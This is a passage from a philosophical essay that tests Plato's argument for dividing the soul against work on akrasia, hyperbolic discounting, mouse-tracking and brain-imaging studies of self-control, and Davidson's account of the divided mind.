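Bobonich's best argument, it seems to me, is based on what Socrates does next, which is to look for evidence that spirit is distinct from reason. If Leontius's reason had approved of looking at the corpses, even briefly, while his spirit was still disgusted, reason and spirit would already have been in conflict and Socrates would have had his evidence. This argument works only if Plato noticed that implication of his own story. Socrates also draws the general lesson that desires sometimes force a person to act "contrary to calculation", which would be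 a strange description of someone whose calculation had just come to agree with his desire.

Kampalios (2008), in *Desire and motivation in Plato's republic and a few other dialogues*, agrees that Leontius keeps his judgement but thinks he is compelled by an appetite that works like an alien force within him. If so, Leontius is not strictly akratic either, on the account Kampalios takes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, which requires that the person act intentionally and believe that an alternative is open to her. Kampalios admits that the story itself doesn't describe Leontius as acting involuntarily. He relies instead on remarks by Aristotle and in a later handbook of Platonism, which he takes to report Plato's view.

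The partition argument does not depend on who is right about this. Plato says that Leontius felt desire and disgust at the same time, before either had won. Such a conflict can end in a change of mind, or without any akrasia, as when the thirsty person refuses the cup. Strict akrasia, in which a person acts against a judgement they still hold, would be especially good evidence of simultaneous conflict. But the story is evidence only of what Plato thought was possible. We need other evidence to know whether strict akrasia really happens, or whether people change their minds and later wrongly remember holding the judgement throughout.

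### Rewards that change places

A person can change her mind and change it back in a perfectly regular way. Psychologists and economists often describe how rewards lose value with delay by using a *hyperbolic* curve:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is the size of the reward, D is the delay before it arrives, k measures how impatient the person is, and V is what the reward is worth to her now. Suppose that k is 1 per day, and that she can have either 50 units on a certain day or 100 units three days after that. Her valuations change as the first date approaches:

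| Days until the smaller reward | Value of 50 units | Value of 100 units | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 7.1 | the larger |
| 2 | 16.7 | 16.7 | neither |
| 1 | 25 | 20 | the smaller |
| 0 | 50 | 25 | the smaller |

The two values are equal when 50/(1 + D) = 100/(4 + D), which gives D = 2. So she prefers the larger reward until two days before the smaller one is due, and after that she prefers the smaller.

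With *exponential* discounting, her preference cannot reverse. Each extra day of delay multiplies the value of a reward by the same fraction, d, so the larger reward is worth 2d³ times as much as the smaller one, however far away they both are. *Neuroeconomic Studies of Impulsivity*, by Glimcher, Kable and Louie, points out that standard economic theory predicts exponential discounting for any single agent who maximises value.

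Someone whose preferences reverse can still be a single agent, though not the kind that the standard theory describes. One formula, with one value of k, produces all of her preferences. On each day she has one ranking of the two rewards, though that ranking changes over time. She never holds opposed rankings at the same time, so the principle of opposites gives us no reason to divide her. She may feel drawn to both rewards, since both have some value for her throughout, but that is true of anyone choosing between two good things.

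Her behaviour is a form of weak akrasia. The smoker who sincerely resolves at breakfast not to smoke, but abandons the resolution by the end of dinner, may be following the same kind of curve.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie, who helped bring these curves into the study of self-control, describes the person's successive states as bargaining with one another. In *Breakdown of Will* (2001), he argues that she can strengthen her resolve by treating today's choice as a precedent. If she expects to repeat it, she is choosing between two series of rewards. Suppose she is one day away from the smaller reward in the table and expects three more such pairs at ten-day intervals. In the first pair alone, she values the smaller reward more, at 25 against 20. Over all four pairs, she values the larger rewards more, at about 33.5 against 33.0, because she prefers the larger reward in each of the three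 later pairs. Ainslie thinks a single lapse can do lasting harm because it weakens her expectation that she will hold out next time.

Ainslie's bargainers, like Schelling's two selves who take turns in command, are *successive selves*, stages of one person that rank options differently. Describing a person this way helps predict that she will make rules for herself or ask for a hotel room without a television. But using it to count agents gives too many. If someone faced a dozen tempting offers in a week, and her preferences reversed at a different point for each, we would have to count a new agent after every reversal.

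It is also uncertain whether people's preferences reverse in the way the table suggests. Glimcher and colleagues gave 10 people a set of 576 to 720 choices between rewards of different sizes and delays. The results departed significantly from both standard theory and models that explain impatience by inner conflict. *An "as soon as possible" effect in human intertemporal decision making* (Kable and Glimcher, 2010) proposes that a reward's value falls hyperbolically with its delay after the soonest reward currently available, instead of its delay from now. If the two rewards in the table were the only ones on offer, the person would then value them at 50 and 25 from the beginning, so she would be consistently impatient and her preference would not reverse.

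### Following the hand

Hyperbolic curves describe changes over days, whereas the Stoics were talking about changes within a moment. Mouse-tracking is one way to study the faster changes. Participants click a button at the bottom of a screen, two options appear in the top corners, and the experimenter records the cursor's path to the chosen option. According to *Focusing on Future Consequences Enhances Self-Controlled Dietary Choices*, the method assumes that the choice process affects hand movements.

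*Resisting Temptation* (Stillman, Medvedev and Ferguson, 2017) used mouse-tracking in four studies of self-control. In one of them, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Your Hands May Reveal the Struggle to Maintain Self-Control*, 81 students made 100 decisions between healthy and unhealthy foods, such as Brussels sprouts and a brownie. They were told to choose, as quickly as possible, the food that would better serve their health and fitness goals. At the end they could take an apple or a candy bar. Those who took the candy bar had tended to move the cursor closer to the unhealthy foods, although *Minding One's Reach (To Eat)* (Lopez, Stillman and colleagues, 2018) describes this relationship as only marginal. Two of the other studies offered students $25 today or $45 in 180 days.

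The shape of the cursor's path matters more here than its length. Some psychologists think that a fast, impulsive system responds to the temptation first and a slower system then overrides it. If so, the cursor should head straight for the brownie and then turn sharply towards the sprouts. If the temptation and the goal compete from the start, the path should be a smooth curve. According to Lopez and colleagues, about 74 percent of the healthy choices showed the smooth curve and about 26 percent showed the sharp turn.

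A later preprint, *The Temporal Dynamics of Self-Control*, used a new method to analyse choices such as $5 today or $20 in three months. It also found both patterns, with abrupt corrections in only a quarter of the choices for the larger, later reward. People with a stronger bias towards the present were more likely to make these corrections.

These results count against the idea that people normally resist temptation by changing their minds once, halfway through. They don't refute the Stoics, because a hand has weight and takes time to change direction. If a person's judgement switched back and forth twenty times a second, the cursor might still trace a smooth curve. The students in the food study also knew the correct answer, because the experimenters had told them to pick the healthier option. A pull towards the brownie on the way to that answer shows some conflict, but it doesn't show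 that a student judged at one moment that she should eat the brownie and at another that she should not.

Information about the two sides may also arrive at slightly different times. Sullivan, Hutcherson and colleagues (2014), in *Dietary self-control is related to the speed...*, used cursor paths to estimate when taste and health each began to influence a choice. As Lopez and colleagues report the result, taste had an effect about 195 milliseconds before health did. So taste may influence the choice alone for a short period, and then both may influence it for a longer one.

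Stillman took the smooth paths as evidence against two separate systems, but I think they are evidence only against two systems that act in sequence. Two systems that were both active from the beginning could produce the same curve, and so could a single system that weighed taste against health.

### One valuation system or two

Brain scans offer more direct evidence about separateness. In 2004, Samuel McClure and three colleagues scanned 14 people as they chose between smaller, earlier sums of money and larger, later ones. The amounts ranged from $5 to $40, and the delays from none to six weeks. The scans used functional MRI, which measures brain activity indirectly by detecting changes in blood oxygen.

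*Time Discounting for Primary Rewards* (McClure, Ericson and colleagues, 2007) summarises the earlier study's findings. Limbic areas associated with reward were more active when one of the options was immediate, while areas of the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex associated with planning responded to all the choices regardless of delay. In the 2004 study, the planning areas were also more active than the reward areas when people chose to wait. McClure's group inferred that two systems value rewards, one especially sensitive to immediate rewards. In 2007 they extended the work to thirsty volunteers choosing between small amounts of juice or water, with delays of minutes instead of weeks.

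Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher challenged this interpretation in 2007. Their participants chose between a fixed immediate sum and a second sum that varied in amount and delay. Activity in the supposedly impatient areas (the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex) rose and fell with the value each participant placed on the delayed money, which the experimenters inferred from that person's choices. This would not be expected if those areas mainly tracked the value of immediate rewards. Kable and Glimcher concluded that a small number of areas represent the value of both kinds of reward and act as a final common pathway to choice.

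Their result suggests that McClure's group could have seen more activity for immediate rewards even without a separate impatient system. People usually value money more if they can have it today, so an area that tracked value in general would tend to be more active when an immediate reward was on offer.

Most later studies favour a shared value signal. *Pubertal testosterone correlates with adolescent impatience and dorsal striatal activity* (2019) found that the left nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, was more active when adolescents chose the larger, later reward. We would expect the opposite from an area that simply promoted immediate gratification. By contrast, *Delay discounting without decision-making* (2015) found that the medial prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum did not distinguish between rewards due in 10 days and in 100 days, which fits McClure's claim that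 immediacy has a special role. But the participants were not choosing between rewards, and the paper acknowledges that they may have ignored the length of the delay.

Even clear confirmation of McClure's account would show only that the brain has distinct parts, not that those parts are agents. An area that responds strongly to immediate rewards need not have its own information or select what the person does. A shared value signal would not show that the brain is undivided, either. *The date/delay effect in intertemporal choice* (2024) describes a model in which separate systems for perception, memory, valuation, comparison and movement all contribute to one decision.

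Functional MRI is also too slow to settle the dispute between Plutarch and the Stoics. The change in blood oxygen that it measures takes several seconds to peak, so two simultaneous impulses could produce the same scan as two that alternated many times a second.

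## The same object and the same respect: when a conflict divides and when it does not

Two simultaneous attitudes are opposites in Plato's sense only if they concern the same object in the same respect. Most everyday conflicts don't meet this condition. Suppose a woman wants a glass of lemonade because it is cold and refuses it because it is full of sugar. She wants something cold and rejects sugar, and these attitudes are not opposed, since a glass of iced water would satisfy both. They seem opposed only if we leave out her reasons and say that she both wants and rejects the lemonade.

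We could also keep the lemonade as the object and say that she is for it in one respect, its temperature, and against it in another, its sugar. Either way, her attitudes don't oppose each other, so we don't need to divide her into separate agents to explain them. Like the architect choosing between two designs, she has partial preferences. If the café has only lemonade, she will have to weigh refreshment against sugar, which a single agent can do, though she may find it hard.

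"In the same respect" can also refer to the person rather than the drink. Brown, in *The Unity of the Soul in Plato's Republic*, points out that Socrates rewords the principle of opposites when he applies it to thirst, saying that a thing cannot do opposites "by the same thing of itself" (439b). Brown takes this to allow that one whole person can stand still by one part of himself and move by another. But if an investigator says that the woman wants the lemonade "with her appetite" and rejects it "with her reason", this removes the opposition only by assuming the parts the investigator was looking for. The investigator should first try to remove it by describing the objects more exactly.

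### Thirst for drink or for good drink

One objection to Plato's partition argument is that it under-generates parts. The argument yields parts only if the thirsty person differs from the woman in the café. If he wants drink but rejects only harmful drink, his attitudes have different objects, just as hers do, and the argument yields no parts.

Plato saw part of the danger and tried to meet it by claiming that plain thirst is for plain drink. Glaucon admits that someone who thinks thirst is for good drink might have a point. Socrates still maintains that thirst taken alone is "of drink only" (439a, in the translation printed in *The Complete Plato*), not of good or bad drink.

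Scholars disagree about how much Socrates is denying. As Duncombe defines it, someone desires a thing *as good* when she believes it is good and desires it because of that belief. A desire is *good-indifferent* if no such belief is part of why she has it. Scholars Duncombe calls traditionalists think that Socrates is introducing good-indifferent desires here, and so giving up the view in Plato's earlier dialogues that people want things only as good. A good-indifferent thirst could make a man want a drink he is sure is bad for him, which would help to explain akrasia.

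Revisionists think Plato kept the earlier view. One of them, Gabriela Carone, separates the definition of thirst from the psychology of thirsty people. Thirst is by definition a desire for drink, but it may also be true that whenever people are thirsty, they want the drink as something good. Similarly, the definition of a house does not mention colour, though every house has a colour.

In *Plato and Tripartition of Soul*, Singpurwalla collects evidence for the revisionists from later in the *Republic*. Socrates says that everyone does everything for the sake of the good (505d–e). He criticises a man who restrains his appetites by force instead of persuading them (554c–d), and it is hard to see how anyone could persuade an appetite that ignored whether its object was worth having. He also describes appetites filling a young man's soul with false beliefs about value (560b–c). Singpurwalla concludes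 that appetites respond to what appears good, without calculating whether it really is good. These passages are good evidence about appetite in general, though none is about thirst.

Scholars still disagree about whether thirst is an exception to the rule that desire is for the good. Vogt thinks that asking this question is too hasty, because every desire has both an unqualified and a qualified dimension. Jessica Moss has argued against "bare urges" and good-independent desires in this part of the *Republic*, and Price's *Plato on the object of thirst* (2022) comments on her argument.

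The partition argument depends less on this dispute than one might expect. If the refusal is of harmful drink, its object differs from that of thirst, whether thirst is for good drink or for drink alone. So even if the traditionalists are right that thirst is for drink alone, Plato also needs the refusal to be of drink alone. But he says the refusal comes from calculation, and a person who calculates will usually have found something wrong with this drink in particular.

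### The hot, sweet drink

We could describe the object more coarsely, as the one cup on the table, which the man both wants and rejects, whatever his reasons. That would yield Plato's two parts, but it would also yield many more parts.

To illustrate the problem, Duncombe supposes that the mythical Tantalus is cold, so his appetite wants a hot drink, and that his appetite also dislikes sweetness. If someone offers him a hot, sweet drink, his appetite both wants and rejects it, so by the principle of opposites appetite itself must have two parts. If the part that wants hot drinks also dislikes bitter ones, hot, bitter coffee will divide that part again. We could keep finding new parts by changing the drink's qualities, so there would be no limit to their number.

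The *Republic* has a less artificial case. As Singpurwalla notes, Plato's appetitive part loves money as well as food, drink and sex, and Socrates describes a money-lover who restrains his other appetites through compulsion and fear. Both sides of this conflict seem to belong to appetite. Socrates says such a man is in a way double (554d–e), but does not divide appetite to explain the conflict.

Treating the parts as agents makes the regress harder to stop. Singpurwalla reports the objection that if each part has its own aim, desires and calculations, each part can have inner conflicts too. If we explain a person's conflict by finding smaller agents inside her, we will have to explain their conflicts the same way, and so on.

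More exact descriptions would stop the regress at once. Tantalus wants heat and dislikes sweetness, so he is no more divided than the woman in the café. But such descriptions would also remove the conflict between thirst and refusal on which the partition argument depends. Plato needs a reason to treat the two cases differently, because both divide the soul if the object is the whole cup, and neither does if the object is whatever feature of the cup attracts or repels the person.

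### Which conflicts should count

Commentators have suggested several reasons. A successful one must imply that appetite is undivided when Tantalus is offered the hot, sweet drink, and that the soul is divided in the man from MacIntyre's objection, who is thirsty but suspects the water.

On one proposal, a conflict divides the soul only when a person has an aversion to one of their own desires. The desire is *first-order*, and the aversion is *second-order* because its object is another attitude. Duncombe, who cites early work by Terence Irwin and an article by John Cooper, gives the example of someone who wants to eat meat and is disgusted by that desire.

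This proposal does not divide appetite, since Tantalus dislikes sweetness but has nothing against his desire for a hot drink. However, the man who suspects the water is unsafe has nothing against his thirst either, and would happily satisfy it from a clean well. The proposal therefore fails to divide him, although Plato's argument is about people like him.

Leontius fits better if he is disgusted by his own desire to look at the corpses. But Singpurwalla describes him in one essay as disgusted with himself for having this interest, and in another as disgusted at the thought of acting on it. Only the first description involves a second-order aversion.

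The principle of opposites also doesn't apply to Leontius if his attitudes are of different orders, because they then have different objects. He desires to look at the corpses, and his second-order aversion is to that desire. A defender could say that someone who hates a desire will normally also want not to act on it. Both attitudes would then be about looking, but the case would become an ordinary first-order conflict. The regress could also return, because a person can be ashamed of her own squeamishness, and we would then need another part to explain an aversion to an aversion.

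Irwin's later work, as Duncombe reports it, instead holds that a conflict divides the soul only if it involves a conception of the good, such as a view of what is best for the agent. This condition gives the result Plato would want in both cases. Tantalus's tastes are not views about what is best for him, so his appetite does not divide. The man who suspects the water has judged it best not to drink but is still thirsty, so his soul does divide.

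But the proposal works only if the traditionalists are right about appetite. If appetite wants things as good, then the drink seems good to Tantalus because it is hot and bad because it is sweet, and his appetite has a conflict about the good. A defender could avoid this by requiring a judgement about what is best overall, which appetite presumably never makes. But then the difference between calculating and merely wanting separates the parts, and it no longer matters whether the two attitudes have the same object.

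### Duncombe's solution from relatives

Duncombe tries to keep the condition about the same object and still avoid both problems. His solution relies on Plato's view of *relatives*, which are things that are what they are in relation to something else. The larger is larger than something, and a father is someone's father. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A relative, when properly specified, relates only to its partner. Fathers may seem to be an exception, because some have sons and others have daughters. But a father, considered simply as a father, relates to "a son or daughter", as Plato says in the *Symposium*.
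2. Desire is a relative, and its partner is the thing desired. Rejection is the opposite of desire, so it is a relative too.
3. Opposite relatives do not always have the same partner, since the large relates to the small and the small to the large. They do have the same partner when one thing marks off a kind of each. Tallness is largeness in height and shortness is smallness in height, so both relate to height.
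4. Thirst is the kind of desire marked off by drink. Its opposite, which Duncombe calls *dipsophobia*, is the kind of rejection marked off by drink. So both relate to drink and to nothing else.

If he is right, someone with thirst and dipsophobia really is in opposite states towards one object. The regress also stops, because a thirsty person can reject a warm drink without rejecting drink itself, and so without the relevant kind of conflict. Tantalus wants hot drink and rejects sweet drink, so his appetite is not divided.

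Duncombe discusses a difficulty that David Sedley raised. If drink relates back to whatever relates to it, then drink has two partners, thirst and dipsophobia, although the first step allows it only one. Duncombe thinks Plato never noticed this problem, but replies that the partition argument needs thirst and dipsophobia to relate to drink and does not need drink to relate back to them. This seems a fair answer.

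More seriously, Duncombe's solution does not divide the man who suspects the water. He rejects only drink that may be contaminated, much as another thirsty person might reject a warm drink. Shorey's examples, King David and Sir Philip Sidney, have the same problem, since each man gave up one particular drink without being averse to drink as such.

Duncombe calls it plausible that people sometimes have thirst and dipsophobia at the same time, but clear examples are rare. Perhaps the best example is rabies, which can make a patient both desperately thirsty and terrified of any liquid. But the rabies patient's aversion comes from a disease, whereas Plato says the thirsty person's refusal comes from calculation.

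The definition of thirst does not tell us whether a particular man wants any drink at all or only clean water, just as a father as such has "a son or daughter", though a particular father may have one daughter and no sons. It would not help Duncombe, then, to say that he is talking about thirst and dipsophobia as such rather than a particular episode. Socrates removed the apparent contradiction in the case of the man who moves his hands while standing still by describing the man more exactly, whereas Duncombe finds an opposition by leaving out the details that explain the thirsty man's refusal.

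Plato may have come to think that "drink" was too rough a description of what thirst is for. In the *Philebus*, usually dated later than the *Republic*, Socrates corrects "thirst is a desire for drink" to "thirst is a desire to be filled with drink." If the man wants to be filled and fears being poisoned, his two attitudes are even less like opposites.

### Leaving the conflicts unrestricted

According to Duncombe, Hendrik Lorenz and Christopher Bobonich oppose limiting the argument to a special kind of conflict. The wording of the *Republic* supports them. Socrates states the principle for opposites in general, and when he lists opposites in the soul, he does not mention second-order attitudes or require either side to involve a judgement about the good.

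Without a restriction, the conflict over the suspect water divides the soul as Plato intended, but the conflict over the hot, sweet drink seems to divide appetite too. *The brute within* (2008), a review of Lorenz's book of the same name, explains that he argues the principle and Plato's examples can show that reason, spirit and appetite are basic parts, with no parts of their own. He therefore cannot accept that appetite is divided, and has to show that it is never really opposed to itself.

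Lorenz's disagreement with Price shows how difficult this is. A man wants to smoke, but buying cigarettes means a tedious trip to the tobacconist's. If his appetite wants him to go because of the cigarettes and wants him not to go because of the bother, it is in conflict with itself. Lorenz denies that appetite has any desire to go. On his account, it has only the desire to smoke and a representation of how to get cigarettes, which guides what the man does.

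Price doubts that a representation could guide the man to the shop without producing further desires. He suggests that either appetite makes the trip briefly attractive, or appetite influences reason, which then briefly desires to go. Price adds that if the man does not feel like going, his appetite has no desire to go. Both philosophers avoid dividing appetite by limiting which desires it can have, and the man's walk to the shop would look the same on either account.

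We don't need these limits if we describe the conflict more precisely. The man wants the trip as a way of getting cigarettes and dislikes it as a tiring walk. He is again one agent weighing a benefit against a drawback, and this conflict gives us no reason to divide him or his appetite.

### Describing both states before counting

The best way to use the principle as a test is to describe both states as finely as the evidence allows, and then ask whether they are still opposed. The evidence has to set a limit, because otherwise an investigator could explain away any conflict by adding detail. She could say, for instance, that a man wanted the cup as it looked from the left and rejected it as it looked from the right. She could do the same with choices that depend on which other options are available. A finer description is justified only if the added detail makes a difference to the person's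 attitude.

The investigator can often check this by changing one feature at a time. If the woman in the café accepts the lemonade when it is made without sugar, she was refusing the sugar. If she loses interest when it is warm, she wanted something cold. If the suspicious man drinks the water once a laboratory has cleared it, he was never averse to drinking. When nobody can change the features, the investigator can ask people for their reasons, though people are sometimes wrong about why they want things.

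The same procedure works for the smoker who wants a cigarette and rejects it. If a nicotine patch removes her craving, she wanted the nicotine. If she would gladly smoke a harmless cigarette, she was rejecting the damage to her health. She is then one agent facing a trade-off, and if she cannot say whether the nicotine or her health matters more to her, her preferences may be incomplete. But she might refuse even the harmless cigarette because she hates depending on anything. The investigator should then ask whether she would smoke a cigarette that is neither harmful nor addictive.

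If the smoker still both wants and rejects the cigarette after the investigator has removed every feature that might explain the difference, her attitudes may be opposed in the way Plato's principle requires. Anyone who concluded from this that she has parts would still have to answer MacIntyre's objection. But she may have parts even if the opposition disappears. A brain with separate mechanisms for taste and planning could produce an ordinary trade-off between coolness and sugar, so an investigator who suspected such mechanisms would need another way to look for them.

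## What a part must have to count as an agent

Even if Plato's partition argument is sound, it leaves open whether the soul's parts are agents. But Plato often writes as if they were. They quarrel, form alliances and agree about which of them should rule. Late in the *Republic*, he depicts reason as a man, spirit as a lion and appetite as a many-headed beast. Brown notes that these descriptions could be false and serve only a practical purpose, such as encouraging readers to improve themselves. But Brown also reports that Rachana Kamtekar, who has studied this personification, denies that Plato would have seen practical value in a wholly false account. If she is right, the parts are like people in some respects, and we need to know which.

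The scholarly debate about appetite suggests five conditions that a part might have to meet before we call it an agent:

- It has goals of its own.
- It has beliefs of its own.
- It can work out the means to its goals.
- It has some conception of its own good.
- It can persuade other parts, or they can persuade it.

### Goals and beliefs

Plato gives each part of the soul a characteristic goal: knowledge for reason, honour or victory for spirit, and profit for appetite. Having a characteristic goal is an easy condition to meet, because every desire is for something. A woman who loves chess and gardening has desires with different goals that compete for her Saturday mornings, but she is obviously one agent. Listing her desires does not show that either goal belongs to a part of her rather than to her as a whole.

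Having its own beliefs looks like a more promising test of whether a part is an agent. In Plato's case of the stick that looks bent in water, one part of the soul relies on measurement while another accepts the appearance. Jessica Moss and Todd Ganson take this to mean that appetite and spirit believe whatever the senses present. If they are right, these parts have beliefs that reason lacks.

Bobonich objects that this would give Plato a bizarre theory of motivation. Greek soldiers who saw a distant Persian army would lose their fear, because spirit would believe that the Persians were the size of ants. A hungry man who bit into a fake apple would still want the next one, and the one after that, until he had tried the whole bowl. Bobonich is arguing about how to read Plato, but his examples also count against the idea that parts of real people have private beliefs. Our fears and appetites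 mostly adjust to what we know. There are exceptions, such as a visitor who trembles on a glass floor that she knows will hold her, though she may be reacting to how the drop looks without believing that she will fall.

A part can share its beliefs with other parts and still count as an agent, just as two colleagues can read the same newspaper and still be two agents. But shared beliefs give an investigator no evidence that the parts are separate agents.

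### The ex-smoker's plan

The most detailed dispute is about planning. In Bobonich's simplest example, a thirsty man sees a Coke machine, believes it will give him a Coke for a dollar, and so comes to want to put a dollar in. Some philosophers would not call this reasoning, because it ends in a desire instead of a belief. Bobonich follows the usual practice among Plato scholars and counts it as means-end reasoning.

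Bobonich argues that Plato's appetite can do this. Socrates calls appetite "money-loving" because money is the easiest means of satisfying desires for food, drink and sex (580e–581a). Lorenz replies that Socrates also calls appetite "unreasoning" (439d) and never explicitly says that appetite itself recognises money as a means. He suggests that children who hear stories praising money come to enjoy it for its own sake. Bobonich answers that children also heard stories praising justice, and far fewer of them came to enjoy justice in that way. The stories also don't explain why people are tempted to cheat on their taxes, since nobody praises tax cheating.

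James Wilberding proposes that appetite learns by association. After a person has often had money and then enjoyed what it bought, appetite starts to take pleasure in having money. Bobonich objects that the enjoyment is more closely associated with spending money than with having it, so appetite should come to love spending. Association also needs repeated experience, but a man might want to try a tax fraud he has only heard about.

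Bobonich's most persuasive example is people who have given up smoking. They sometimes devise elaborate plans for getting cigarettes, and then feel an urge to take the first step while still judging it best not to smoke. If this urge came from reason, reason would conflict with itself and, by the partition argument, would have to be divided. So Bobonich attributes both the urge and the plan to appetite.

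Lorenz thinks appetite needs only the desire to smoke and a representation of going to the shop, buying cigarettes and smoking one. Bobonich doubts that a remembered sequence could guide anyone in practice. If it was raining in the memory, it is unclear whether the man would still go when it is dry. He may also remember flying across the country and buying cigarettes in an airport gift shop, and an appetite with no concept of a means has no reason to prefer the shop around the corner. If the shop is about to close and he can reach it in time only by driving there, which he has never done, Lorenz's account implies that his appetite would still send him on foot.

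These objections show that something in the man understands means and ends, but it need not be his appetite. Reason could make the plan without wanting the cigarettes, just as a locksmith can explain how to open a safe she doesn't want to rob. Bobonich asks why reason would share such information with appetite. That is a good question if they are two agents with separate stores of knowledge, but if the man is one agent, he can use whatever he knows to satisfy his craving. So means-end reasoning is good evidence of an agent, but it doesn't show whether that agent is the appetite or the man.

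### A good of its own

Bobonich thinks that a part capable of planning must have some conception of itself as lasting through time, because the means come before the end. He also thinks appetite has a modest conception of its own good, which consists largely of pleasure. Appetite only has to be able to find things good because they are pleasant and, in a virtuous person, to prefer pleasures that satisfy it to pleasures that leave it wanting more, which it can do without a theory of the good.

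Part of Bobonich's evidence is Socrates' criticism of the money-lover for restraining his appetites by force instead of persuading them. Charles Kahn objects that the man never tries persuasion, so the passage does not show that his appetites could have agreed with a judgement about what is good. Bobonich replies that the criticism would be pointless if nobody could persuade an appetite.

He gives two examples of what such persuasion might be like. In the first, someone about to eat a piece of bread learns that it is spoiled and stops wanting it. In the second, reason persuades appetite that a smaller helping than it expected would be healthier, and a general desire to eat healthily becomes a desire for that amount.

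Neither example seems to involve two parties. The woman with the bread has learned something and changed her mind about eating it, as any single agent would. Bobonich himself calls this a relatively weak form of persuasion, because her general desire for bread stays the same. He thinks reason may also be able to persuade appetite itself if the parts are agent-like. But appetite would then have to lack information that reason has, or be able to consider that information and disagree. A smoker may tell her craving to wait until tomorrow, but this doesn't show that the craving is an agent, since people also talk to their cars. We would have better evidence of a second agent if the craving replied with considerations new to her.

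### The homunculus regress

The more like an agent we take a part to be, the less it helps us explain the person. A *homunculus*, Latin for "little man", is an inner agent that theorists use to explain what the whole person does. Theories of this kind face the regress described earlier, since each inner agent also needs explaining.

Bobonich accepts that an appetite with a conception of its overall good could itself be akratic, and so be divided in turn, but he says every interpretation of the parts faces some version of this problem. That is a reasonable defence of his reading of Plato, but it doesn't help determine how many agents there are.

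Daniel Dennett replied to the general problem in *Brainstorms* (1978) that homunculi are harmless if each is less intelligent than the agent it helps to explain. A team of clerks who each do one dull task can together do something clever. A team of even duller clerks could do each clerk's work, and so on, until the tasks are so simple that a machine could do them. But this reply stops the regress by making the parts less and less like agents. The parts stop being agents somewhere between the smoker and her nerve cells, possibly at the first level below the smoker.

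Lorenz describes an appetite simple enough to limit the regress, but if Bobonich is right, it could not work out how to reach a shop before it closes. The appetite Bobonich describes could do this, but it uses language, makes plans and has a view of its own good, so it is not much simpler than the person it was supposed to explain.

### What makes the parts one soul

If a person has several agent-like parts, we also need to know what makes them one soul. Brown asks why a woman's reason, spirit and appetite form a whole, while her reason and appetite together with her neighbour's spirit do not. The question matters because we hold the whole woman responsible whichever part moved her to act, and because she seems to have a single consciousness.

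Brown rejects the reading of Plato on which a person's parts are united by sharing a body, because Plato holds that the soul rules the body and treats a thing's unity as internal to it. Comparing the soul to a parent-teacher organisation, whose members form one agent because they share an intention, also fits Plato poorly. People can form and dissolve such groups by choice, whereas Plato treats the soul as a natural whole.

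Brown's own answer draws on Plato's *Phaedrus*, where Socrates says that a speech should be composed like a living creature, with parts that fit each other and the whole. Brown generalises this: several things form a whole when their organisation allows the whole to perform its function. A badly built ship is still a ship if it can float, but a pile of planks is not. In the same way, a soul in conflict is still one soul if it is orderly enough to do its work, which is living.

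Brown finds two principles in the *Republic* that help to produce this order. First, when someone's desires flow strongly towards one thing, they weaken for others, like a stream that has been partly diverted (485d). Second, the dominant part brings the rest into some agreement with it. For example, a young man who sees his honour-loving father killed or ruined starts to calculate that pursuing money would be safer. Neither effect passes directly between people, so your appetites do not automatically weaken when your neighbour becomes more ambitious.

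An investigator could test for these effects by strengthening one desire and checking whether the others weaken. But two sisters who share an allowance would show a similar pattern, since when one spends more on sweets, the other has less to spend on comics. Brown thinks the parts are distinct subjects that together make up one soul, so on his view, showing that the soul is one does not show that it contains only one agent.

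### The man and the branch

In *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) bases his argument for dividing the mind on irrationality instead of opposites. He adapts an example from Sigmund Freud. A man walking in a park trips on a branch and throws it into a hedge so that it won't endanger anyone else. On the tram home, he realises that it may be sticking out of the hedge, so he gets off, goes back and returns the branch to the path. His behaviour is odd but not irrational, because at each step he has a belief and a desire that cause his action and also show why it seemed sensible to him.

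Davidson then changes the case so that, on the tram, the man judges that going back is not worth the time and trouble, all things considered, but goes back anyway. This is strict akrasia. The man is irrational because he accepts the principle that he ought to do whatever he judges best, and his desire to move the branch makes him ignore it. He also had reasons on both sides, as most people do, but that is not irrational.

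His desire to move the branch gives him a reason to go back, which he has already weighed and found insufficient. The desire also causes him to override his principle that he should follow his best judgement, though it is no reason to reject that principle. So one mental state has caused another without being a reason for it.

One person's mental state often causes another person's without being a reason for it. Davidson imagines growing a beautiful flower because he wants someone to enter his garden. She longs to see the flower and comes in. His desire caused hers, but it was not her reason, and she may not even know about it. He suggests that something similar happens within one person. We may draw a boundary within the person where this happens, provided each side has its own supporting structure of beliefs and desires. Each side must also be more consistent than the whole person, or the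 comparison with two people would fail.

An advantage of this criterion is that ordinary conflict does not divide a mind. Davidson says that a person who weighs two considerations against each other must have both in the same division of the mind. But if the criterion did not also require a supporting structure, it would produce far too many divisions. For example, a man's memory of a holiday might make him think of an unpaid bill. The memory would cause the thought without being a reason for it, but we would not divide his mind because of that.

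It is difficult for two parts to meet this requirement without sharing many beliefs. Davidson argues that we cannot attribute beliefs one at a time, because nobody can think that a piece of ice is melting without having many other beliefs about ice, water and cold. The part of the man that sends him back to the park therefore needs beliefs about branches, hedges and trams, and so does the part that judges it best to stay on the tram. Davidson accepts this and compares the parts to overlapping territories. Each part might have enough beliefs and desires to meet List's three conditions for agency. But if they share almost all their beliefs, it is simpler to say that the man is one agent, and that one of his desires influences him more than he thinks it should.

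John Heil defends an explanation of this simpler kind. In his example, someone acts against his own better judgement by insulting a man named Wayne, because his desire to do so is stronger than its place in his ranking would suggest. In *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*, Amen objects that this explains the action but not its irrationality. Davidson treats an intention as an unconditional judgement that the action is desirable. Amen argues that the intention to insult Wayne therefore contradicts the principle of following one's best judgement, and that an undivided mind could not hold both.

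Heil has the stronger argument in this exchange. A woman who thinks she ought to answer her letters but doesn't has failed by her own standards. That makes her irrational, but it doesn't mean she believes a contradiction. Bobonich also says that the best explanation of akrasia separates how strongly a desire moves someone from how good they judge its object to be, and that this doesn't require dividing the mind into parts.

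### Planners, censors and tropisms

Self-deception seems to offer better evidence for a second agent. Suppose a man learns that his business is failing and convinces himself that it is doing well. The difficulty, as *The Puzzle of Self-Deception* describes it, is how someone can believe one thing and yet intentionally cause himself to believe another. The man seems to need the unwelcome belief to carry out the deception, but he must lose it for the deception to succeed.

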